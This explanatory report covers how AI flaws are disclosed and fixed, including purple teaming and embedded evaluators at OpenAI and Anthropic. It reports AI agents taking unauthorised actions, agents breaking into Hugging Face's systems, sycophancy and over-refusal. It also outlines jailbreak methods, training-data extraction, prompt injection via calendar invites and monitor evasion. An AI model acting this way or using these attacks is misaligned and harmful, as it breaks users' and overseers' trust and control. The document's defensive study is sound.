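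In January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of terms that companies can use to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and legally protect the testers (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to give people who study unintended AI behaviour protections similar to those security researchers have. Such protections would fill the main gap in policies written for ordinary software. But the terms protect researchers only if model developers adopt them, and there is little public evidence yet that the leading developers have.

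## Disclosing flaws that cannot be fully fixed

A student who finds a flaw in the email assistant has to decide whom to tell and when, even if the developer has promised not to sue her. If she publishes at once, criminals can exploit the flaw before anyone repairs it. If she tells only the developer, it may do nothing, and customers will keep using a product that leaks their mail. Computer security specialists have spent about 30 years working out a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed time. This works best when someone can fix the flaw within that time, but flaws in language models often can't be fixed that quickly.

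### How disclosure works in software

Suppose the flaw is an ordinary bug in the program that opens attachments. A malformed PDF makes the program run code that an attacker has hidden in the file. The student (the *finder*) reports the bug to the company that makes the program (the *vendor*), which checks that it is real. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if ten other companies use the same program, she can turn to a *coordinator* such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which can contact the companies and help them agree on a date for making the bug public. Everyone keeps the bug secret until then, during an *embargo* that commonly lasts 90 days. The vendor uses this time to write a patch, usually a small change to the code. Customers then learn from a public notice which versions have the bug and which one to install.

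The finder's right to publish at the end of the process gives the vendor a reason to hurry. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that this right is also the finder's main recourse if the vendor denies that the flaw exists. Governments have made parts of this system compulsory. US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to adopt coordinated disclosure.

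Two shared catalogues help people discuss the same flaw without confusion. *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (CVE), which the American nonprofit MITRE has managed since 1999, gives a number to each publicly known vulnerability. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE) lists the types of mistake that cause them. The PDF bug would have its own CVE number, and its CWE entry might be "out-of-bounds write", a programming error that occurs in many unrelated products. Customers can use the CVE number to check whether they need an update, and programmers can learn from the CWE entry what to avoid.

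Many companies also run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a published scope. According to Cattell and colleagues, Microsoft's AI bounty excluded prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model will read) unless they reached another user's privileged information. Under that rule, the hidden line in the invoice would probably earn a reward because it sends a user's messages to a stranger, but it would earn nothing if it only made the assistant reply in rhyme. A few bounties have covered flaws outside security, such as Twitter's 2021 bounty for bias in its photo-cropping algorithm.

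### Where AI strains the process

A harmful output may not count as a vulnerability under the CVE programme's definition, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. When OLMo described an invented Nevada law at DEF CON, no one had broken into a system. Isolated mistakes are also normal for a model. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is of little use to the vendor, but a simple method for getting any message past the filter is valuable.

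Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. One, a debatable case, concerned an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that revealed enough about its scores for an attacker to build a copy and practise on it. Researchers who bypassed another company's malware detector got a public notice from CERT/CC but no CVE number.

CERT/CC has since applied the word "vulnerability" to jailbreaks. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) described "Time Bandit", an attack that gets past ChatGPT's safeguards with questions about a particular period in history. Three months later, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described attacks that worked on several companies' services, including Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In one, the attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional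 scene, then a second scene inside it where no safety rules apply. The other starts by asking the model how it should *not* reply to a request (The Hacker News, 2025).

Two language models may have the same weakness because their developers trained them in similar ways, even if the companies share no code. The finder or the coordinator then has to test each model or contact every developer that might be affected. This is harder to trace than a flaw shared by conventional software products, which usually comes from shared code, so a coordinator can ask which products contain the faulty component.

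A flaw may also have no patch. Sinha and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by making small changes to a picture. Researchers have studied the problem for over a decade and made little progress. A developer may be able to retrain the model or narrow what the product does, but either could take longer than 90 days and still leave part of the flaw.

It is unclear what should happen when the embargo ends and nobody has a fix. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such flaws may need longer embargoes and coordination among more parties. A longer wait makes sense if the developer is making progress, but an open-ended one would remove the deadline that the process depends on. It might be better to set a later fixed date and publish earlier if the developer finishes the mitigations it can manage. Majumdar and colleagues note that an organisation can benefit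 from knowing about a risk its red team finds even if it doesn't address it. Customers can benefit too. Someone who knows that the assistant obeys text in attachments can switch off attachment summaries while she waits for a fix.

Developers can't recall a model's weights once they have released them. They can publish a safer version, but an attacker who wants malware will keep the old one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that developers cannot mitigate vulnerabilities after releasing such a model. This is true of people who misuse their own copy, but a little too pessimistic about products. A company that has built an email assistant on openly released weights can still add a filter or make the assistant ask before it sends anything. A public notice of a flaw is therefore useful to companies that run the model, even though attackers also learn what to try from it.

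A developer that hosts its model can change it for everyone overnight. But customers often can't tell which version they are using, and after a change, outsiders can no longer reproduce the original flaw. They may have to take the developer's word both that the flaw existed and that it is gone.

### Training data in ChatGPT and Gemini

In July 2023, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output text it had memorised in training. After several hundred repetitions, the model sometimes began producing unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) checked the output against nine terabytes of text from the internet and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. For about $200, they recovered more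 than 10,000 examples. An automated search of 15,309 outputs flagged phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of them.

The researchers followed the software process closely. They told OpenAI on 30 August, seven weeks after the discovery, and waited 90 days before publishing. They also shared their results with the developers of the other models they had studied. Other people had independently found the trick in early August but had not realised that the strange text was training data, so the embargo mainly kept the trick's significance secret.

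OpenAI blocked the attack. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post for a general audience, the researchers distinguish between patching an exploit, in this case the request to repeat a word, and patching a vulnerability, in this case the model's memorisation of its training data. According to Security Affairs, the researchers believed OpenAI had not fixed the vulnerability.

Even the fix for the exploit may not have reached every service. A reporter for The Decoder tried the prompt on a version of GPT-3.5 hosted by Microsoft and still got random text after the repetitions, but could not confirm that it came from the training data. Through OpenAI's own service, the model kept repeating the word.

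There is better evidence that the underlying vulnerability remained. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a second attack, which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 of the passages they had already extracted, so that it continued a text instead of chatting. About 17% of the tokens it then produced belonged to copied passages, compared with 0.08% for the normal chatbot. None of the copied passages they counted came from the fine-tuning data. The attack also worked on GPT-4, where the repeated-word trick had failed. The researchers thought it would be hard to block without significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

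They also tried the repeated-word attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that Google released after the attack became public. Gemini drifted off the task in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Copied training data made up 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs and came from 23 documents. Sinha and colleagues cite this as a coordination failure because Google released models with a vulnerability that researchers had already disclosed and OpenAI had already patched. They suggest better coordination might have prevented this.

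The case is weaker evidence for that than it first appears. Google did not need a warning from OpenAI, because the attack was public before Gemini's release. Seven of the ten people who wrote the 2023 paper listed Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, as an affiliation. The people responsible for Gemini may never have heard from those colleagues, which would make the coordination failure internal to Google. They may equally have known about the flaw but been unable to remove it, or decided that such rare leaks were acceptable. Nasr and colleagues do not say which, and an agreement between Google and OpenAI to exchange reports would have made little difference in any of these cases.

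The two companies' models also only partly shared the flaw, since Gemini leaked far less than ChatGPT. All 12 open models the researchers tested drifted off the repeated word at least sometimes, but the ones whose leak rates they describe almost never produced training data when they drifted. Drifting therefore seems common, while the amount of text that leaks varies widely.

For such cases, Sinha and colleagues more usefully suggest treating the general flaw as CWE treats a type of weakness, and each working attack as CVE treats a single vulnerability. The general entry might cover language models reproducing memorised training data, with the "poem" prompt against GPT-3.5 as one numbered example. OpenAI could close the example when it blocked the prompt, while the general entry stayed open. The developer of a new model would then know to test for leaks of any kind, not just to block the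 known prompt.

Later work suggests that the general entry would still be open. *Production LLM Copyright Extraction*, from the security vendor Promptfoo's catalogue, describes another attack that recovers long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models. It lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among those evaluated. Promptfoo notes that its reference number for the attack is not a CVE number, so a developer who searches only the CVE catalogue could miss it.

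### Whether AI needs its own institutions

Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming and use its institutions. Cattell and colleagues want a separate process for AI flaws, modelled on the one for software flaws. They disagree partly because they have different flaws in mind.

Sinha and colleagues accept that AI may differ in kind from ordinary software, but deny that its vulnerabilities do. They argue that a vulnerability in a complex AI product is more likely to come from the way the model and the surrounding software depend on each other than from the model alone. The hidden line in the invoice, which involves both the model and the mail software, is a good example. A recruitment model that ranks women below equally qualified men fits the argument less well, because it can do harm without an attacker and there may be nothing wrong with the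 software around it.

Cybersecurity also deals with flaws that patches cannot fully fix. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors, which save time by guessing what a program will do next and can leave traces of secret data as a result. Specialists consider a general patch impossible. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design because networks largely accept this information without checking it, but it is too entrenched to replace. In both cases, companies fix the particular attacks they can, make others harder to carry out and add further layers of defence.

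Spectre is a persuasive comparison because, like the hidden line, it is one weakness that allows many attacks, and blocking one leaves the others. The internet's routing protocol is a more awkward example, because cybersecurity's institutions have managed the problem for decades without getting rid of it. Sinha and colleagues sensibly conclude from this that developers still have time to choose designs that stay safe when the model fails, because AI products do not yet depend on an insecure design that everyone has to keep.

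Cybersecurity already has coordinators, disclosure procedures and people who know how to run them. Sinha and colleagues expect that extending these to AI would be faster and cheaper than starting again, which is another reason to use them. CERT/CC, one of the existing coordinators, has published notices warning of jailbreaks in several developers' models. The notices support their expectation to some extent, but they show only that the coordinator can warn people, not that the developers fixed anything.

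Cattell and colleagues observe that many AI flaws are failures to do what the developer intended, so nobody can judge them by a universal definition. Meta published an extensive model card for Llama 2, while Mistral released a model for other companies to adapt, with few stated limits. A hateful reply might therefore be a flaw in Llama 2 but expected behaviour in Mistral's model. CVE, by contrast, uses the same definition of a vulnerability for every product.

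Under their proposed *coordinated flaw disclosure*, each developer would describe the system's purpose and known problems in its model card. A finder would submit prompts and replies that contradict the card. The developer could reject the report by arguing that the behaviour was intended or outside the stated scope, or that the sample was unrepresentative, and the finder could appeal to an independent panel. After accepting a report, the developer would keep the examples and rerun them on later versions to check whether the flaw had returned.

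The panel is there because a developer is often the only party that can check whether a flaw exists. Suppose a researcher sends 20 examples of the recruitment model treating women unfairly, and the company replies that its records of 100,000 applications show no such pattern. The researcher can't see those records, but a panel could examine them in confidence. This is a good argument for independent appeals, but less clearly one for new institutions, because Cattell and colleagues themselves note that MITRE, HackerOne and Bugcrowd already have ways to settle disputes over software flaws.

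The main weakness of the proposal is that the developer writes the model card. A developer could avoid reports by promising very little, or by listing an embarrassing flaw as a known limitation. The proposal explicitly lets it exclude problems that it does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within a year. At DEF CON, every repair made to OLMo during the event was a change to its card. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which makes flaws in a use reportable once enough people use the model that way, even if the card doesn't mention it. They don't specify how many people would be enough, and the clause would do little to constrain a developer that could choose the number itself.

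Sinha and colleagues better explain flaws that an attacker can exploit, including those that nobody can fully repair, such as the hidden line and the training-data leaks. Cattell and colleagues better explain bias, invented facts and other failures where the difficulty is deciding whether the model behaves as promised. Both kinds of flaw could go through the same reporting system if someone sorted them on arrival, so that security specialists judged the leaks and people who understand hiring and statistics judged the recruitment model.

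### Reporting channels and warnings between developers

Finders in 2025 and 2026 had plenty of places to report an AI flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them for FLARE-AI. These eight show how much the rules vary:

| Channel | Whose systems | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Coordination with other organisations | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
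| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Google's | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | No | No | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN bounty | Anyone's | Most flaws | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Anyone's | Security incidents | No | Yes | No |
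| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Most flaws | Yes | No | Yes |

Of the 12 channels, three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated in some form with other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know the developers' channels existed, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. The scope rules are also hard to follow. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme covers only three, and it sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

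People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. A developer with a month to respond can test a repair properly, but one with a day may have to switch a feature off. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked about publication.

Developers seem to exchange flaw reports much less than they collect them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The "yes" entries in the table are consistent with this, because a company can have a procedure for working with other organisations and never use it to warn a rival. Some exchange may still happen, since a survey of reporting forms could easily miss a private agreement or a phone call between two security teams.

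Developers have a reason to keep reports to themselves, because warning a competitor gives away research and admits that their own product had the flaw. When Irregular's misconfigured tests affected four developers in 2026, the other developers seem to have learned of the problem through their shared supplier, not directly from Anthropic. Many flaws involve no shared supplier who could pass on the warning, so the finder has to contact each developer herself. Several researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to send such a flaw, and the answer was often several forms, each with its own requirements.

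FLARE-AI lets the finder fill in one form and send the report to any of dozens of developers, as well as coordinators and public databases. If she names an affected model, the software adds the relevant recipients. CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, helped build the system. Its main advantage over an exchange run by developers is that it does not depend on their willingness to help each other.

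Wider sharing also makes it harder to keep an embargo. If each of 12 recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report before the agreed date, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). That risk is probably worth taking when a dozen developers can each start work on a mitigation. It is harder to justify when most recipients only keep records, so a finder with an unpublished attack should probably send it first to the affected developers and one coordinator, and to the public databases after the embargo. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of theft by not storing reports centrally, where they would be a tempting target. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported or repaired.

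## Attackers and defenders working in the same exercise

Someone who reports a flaw through FLARE-AI or a company's own form may wait weeks to learn whether anyone could reproduce it. An evaluator working on the flaw in the same room as the engineers who maintain the email assistant's defences could find out in minutes. Cybersecurity specialists call this *purple teaming* because it combines a red team of attackers with a blue team of defenders. The two teams share what they see and repair flaws as they go.

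Defion, a security firm, says in its glossary entry *Purple Team* that defenders in a traditional red-team test don't know when or how the attack will come. They usually learn the details from a report after the attackers have finished, whereas in a purple-team exercise they watch the attack happen.

Purple teaming also differs from giving one team both jobs, as the company with the virtual try-on app did, because the evaluator's job is still to break the assistant and the engineer's is still to protect it. Thales' *Blue team + Red team = Purple team* describes purple teaming as a way of working, not necessarily a separate team, so a developer could try it for a day without reorganising its teams.

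### One cycle

Suppose the evaluator sends her malicious calendar invitation to a test account while an engineer watches the assistant's internal logs. She can see only that the contact list left the account in 6 of 20 attempts. The engineer can see that the filter for suspicious instructions checked the user's question each time but never the invitation.

The evaluator and the engineer can now see that the attack worked because the engineers built the filter for emails and attachments, and whoever later added the calendar connection did not route it through the filter. If the evaluator had not had the logs, they might have blamed the model and suggested retraining it. The engineer had no reason to look at the calendar before the attack.

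The engineer reroutes the calendar text, which takes an hour. The evaluator immediately sends the invitation another 20 times, and nothing leaks. She then moves the instruction from the event's description to its location field, and the contact list leaks again because the new route covers only descriptions. They start a second cycle the same afternoon. If she had only sent a written report, she would have discovered the second gap at the formal retest, perhaps a month later.

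The retest still needs a few hundred attempts, which a program can run overnight, and some wordings that the evaluator has not shown even to the engineer working beside her. An engineer can change a filter or a permission while the evaluator waits, but retraining a model can take much longer, and then the two sides have to meet in rounds.

### Microsoft's rounds of attack and repair

Microsoft prepared its small Phi-3 language models for release in 2024 through repeated rounds of training and testing, which *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) calls a "break-fix" cycle. One team collected examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them and ran automated safety tests to choose the most promising versions. Microsoft's AI red team then attacked those versions, and the weaknesses it found helped determine the training examples for the next round.

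The red team worked independently of the people who trained the models, and did not necessarily test the same kinds of harm the training examples covered. Its members imitated both users who simply ask for harmful content and users who know some common jailbreaks and tricks for disguising a request.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content when Microsoft tested them on prompts that the red team had used. Haider and colleagues give no figures for individual rounds, so each round's contribution is unknown. Four rounds that each removed 30% of the harmful replies would produce about the same result (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). So would a first round that removed 70%, followed by three that together removed a sixth of the rest, and in that case Microsoft could have stopped early with little loss.

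The comparison also starts from models with no safety training, so some of the improvement must come from ordinary safety training on public examples, which Microsoft could have done without a red team. Haider and colleagues believe that the cycle dealt with many more risks than a single round of training usually can, but they did not publish a test comparing the two. They also do not say whether they kept any of the red team's prompts out of training. If they trained on all of them, the 75% may partly measure how well the models learned the reported attacks.

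A cycle that concentrates on harmful replies can also make a model refuse too much. On a public test of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, Microsoft's 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones. A Llama 3 model of similar size, made by Meta, refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3 did better on the harmful prompts, but customers might still prefer Llama 3 because it refused far fewer harmless ones.

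The red team later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages. The model resisted common jailbreaks in all four, but a role-play spread over several messages still produced harmful content in every language, including English.

Several members of the red team later wrote *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations. They explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams develop the mitigations. The Phi-3 work was therefore closer to a series of red-team tests than to purple teaming, since the red team shared its findings between attacks rather than during them.

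Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that purple teaming may make attacks harder than a single round of red-teaming does, because a mitigation can introduce new risks that someone has to look for. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and a single round is a weak baseline. It would be more useful to compare continuous joint work with the repeated rounds Microsoft already had.

One of their cases shows why the diagnosis matters. The red team found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and that a malicious file could make the service reach internal systems. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without access to network resources, which should also limit the damage from future flaws in the program.

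### OpenAI's work with two government institutes

In 2025, OpenAI let two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attack its products and safeguards, and fixed the flaws they found. The most detailed account is OpenAI's own *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and other software for its user. Early access helped the testers understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which planted text redirects the model. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated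 attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day. This was fast partly because the testers knew exactly whom to tell. The type of flaw probably helped too, because engineers can often patch conventional software in hours, while nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore planted text. OpenAI does not explain what it changed or say whether CAISI repeated the attack afterwards. Judging by OpenAI's description, this was mostly a red-team test with unusually good communication between the testers and the engineers.

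The work with UK AISI was much closer to purple teaming. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two sides met about once a week, sometimes with the engineers responsible for a particular problem. OpenAI also used earlier results to build special versions for testing.

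UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, so if a monitor missed a dangerous request, they could look there for the reason. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain its classifiers, the programs that sort content into harmful and harmless. Testing the whole product was particularly useful because it exposed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

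OpenAI reports that UK AISI concluded the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works for many different harmful requests, and they set off a large number of warnings while developing it. OpenAI infers that it would probably notice a real attacker and eventually ban them, but the exercise did not test this because OpenAI had switched off its system of bans so that UK AISI could keep working. OpenAI also gives no success rates from before and after, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was.

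Anthropic did similar work with both institutes, which tested successive versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic then redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic doesn't report how well the new design worked.

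The institutes' accounts add very little. Two weeks after the companies' posts, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete improvements, but gave no figures and referred readers to the companies' posts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that its testers had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details, and referred readers to the same posts. The institutes evidently did not object to the companies' accounts, but they did not supply an independent one.

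OpenAI writes that CAISI first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless, while CyberScoop attributes this opinion to OpenAI's engineers. An independent account would help here, because CyberScoop's version is a much stronger argument for outside testing. In that version, outsiders proved that the developer had underestimated a serious flaw, rather than correcting their own mistake. CyberScoop's wording is close to OpenAI's, so the difference may be a slip, but only the people involved could settle it.

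This kind of work also depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in its tests, 17 of them by the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic has not given a reason for its decision, so it is unclear whether the two events are connected. It had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but Ticong points out that it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let UK AISI test it. UK AISI may still get access to Mythos 5.1, but it has lost the chance to find flaws in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

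### Rivals testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results on 27 August. Each company tested the other's models through an API and relaxed some of its own filters so that the other could run its tests.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that OpenAI's o3 model behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude models and found that they were good at putting the developer's instructions before the user's but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.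 In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

Exchanging tests helps developers catch behaviour that their own tests miss. Bowman and colleagues point out that there are too many ways to design test scenarios for any one team to explore them all, and OpenAI valued some of Anthropic's because they covered behaviour it had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing by a model. The companies also learned about weaknesses in their own methods. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of the transcripts, almost certainly because they were unused to the format. OpenAI found that its automatic grader had made mistakes in one jailbreak test. After OpenAI accounted for those mistakes, Claude did about as well as o3.

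An OpenAI engineer sitting with Anthropic's testers would probably have noticed the tool problem on the first day. The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, but they did not diagnose flaws together or retest repaired models. Anthropic could not run tests that depended on OpenAI's private reasoning text. It could show that GPT-4.1 helped with a dangerous request but had little way to find out why.

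The results also came too late to affect the release of the models. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before publishing the results, and it reports that GPT-5 is less sycophantic and more resistant to misuse. It also says Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, so the exercise may have confirmed its plans more than it changed them. Anthropic reports progress in Claude Opus 4.1 but doesn't credit the exercise.

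Competition makes this arrangement fragile. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the month the results appeared, over an alleged breach of its terms of service. The testing had already finished, but a similar dispute could interrupt a future exercise. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to run might be easier to expand.

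In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* both rely on a report by The Information, so they are effectively one source. The terms could still change. A contract could make access harder to withdraw during a dispute, but the companies would still work through APIs and see only models that customers can already buy.

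Neither company would keep the other's data from the tests, which protects trade secrets but could make fixes harder to check. If Anthropic had to delete every reply from an OpenAI model, it could not show six months later that a new version behaved better. The agreement should at least let testers keep their own prompts, the version numbers and a count of failures.

### Surprise and the written record

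The European Central Bank (ECB) allows purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together, only as a last resort during a live TIBER-EU test. TIBER-EU is a framework for simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms, in which the red team attacks working systems while most of the firm's staff don't know about the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes purple teaming at this stage as a way to continue a test that would otherwise end early, and requires a proposal from the firm's control team and the agreement of the test manager. The ECB's older *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* gives the example of a test that could affect the systems customers rely on. After the attack, the red team and the defenders hold a joint exercise to learn from it.

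This order makes sense because a secret attack tests whether the defenders notice anything, and the firm can't repeat that test once everyone knows what happened. Surprise matters when testing the staff who watch for misuse, because they will look harder if they know when the evaluator is attacking. It matters less for the email assistant's filter, which will treat a malicious invitation the same way whether or not the engineers expect it, provided they don't adjust the filter for the test. The evaluator should therefore spend a few days attacking from ordinary-looking test accounts, with only her two contacts informed, before she sits down with the engineer.

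Months of weekly meetings could also narrow the range of attacks that testers try, as one researcher interviewed by Ren and colleagues feared. For the last round, a developer could bring in a tester who has not attended the meetings. UK AISI's experience suggests that the benefits of familiarity can outweigh this narrowing, since its testers used their knowledge of the system's design to create attacks. But some of the flaws they found would have been much harder to discover for a criminal without that access, so the developer still has to decide which ones to repair first.

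Losing the written record seems more serious than losing surprise. If the evaluator mentions the calendar gap and the engineer closes it within two hours, neither may bother to write it up. The fix protects customers, but without a write-up nobody outside the exercise will learn that the assistant had been leaking contacts since its launch, or that a rival's assistant might do the same. OpenAI mentions more than a dozen reports from UK AISI but does not list them, and Microsoft's 75% figure does not show what happened in each round.

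A shared log would prevent much of this with little effort. For each attack, it should record the version tested, the number of attempts and successes, the engineer's change, and the retest result. Each side should keep a copy. Before the first repair, the evaluator should also run her full set of attacks on a version that nobody is allowed to change, so that she has results for a system she didn't help to fix.

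If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the engineers should fix it at once, and the evaluator can reconstruct the baseline later from a saved copy of the old version. If the company is using her test to decide whether to launch the assistant, the engineers should wait until she has finished. A few days' delay does not harm customers, because they don't have the product yet.

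## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

During the joint exercise, the evaluator worked with the engineer on a version of the email assistant that the company had picked, and left when they had finished. She never learned how the company had trained the assistant, or whether its staff had complained months earlier about the calendar. An *embedded evaluator*, who works inside a developer but is still employed by her own organisation, might find out both. She usually works on one of the developer's laptops and has access to some of its internal systems and staff.

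In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that outside testing means little without access inside the company. Employees may use a model long before customers get it, and a misaligned model could do serious harm during that time, such as by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A test of the finished model would not reveal harm done during internal use or gaps in those procedures. Apollo's main example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. By Apollo's account the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

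Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

### Early exercises in 2026

METR had already reviewed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models produce before answering, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose publicly.

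After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let outside investigators onto its premises. According to Mother Jones, there were three, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

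The inquiry illustrates why access can't replace time. The investigators had more material than they could read, and giving them twice as much would not have helped. They did disclose this weakness, so readers know to treat the details with some caution.

METR and Redwood Research also tried a longer stay at OpenAI, each sending one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Only OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the evaluators had not verified the company's fixes.

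The two researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The cutoff was sensible because findings about a system that changes every few days are hard to interpret, but the system described in the public summary was at least three months old when the summary came out on 22 October. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers can't tell whether the redactions were trivial or hid the most worrying findings. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

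### METR at Anthropic

A week before that summary appeared, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. CNA reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report.

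This last point may matter as much as the laptops. An escorted visitor mostly gets answers to the questions she asks, while someone who works near the engineers for months might also hear about a problem she didn't know to ask about, because an engineer complains about it.

It is slightly unclear what METR can't see. CNA lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits, but UA.News says Anthropic can have these removed from METR's published reports. This matters because an evaluator who has studied the architecture can use it in her judgement even if she can't describe it. CNA's version is probably more reliable, since UA.News is summarising another outlet's story.

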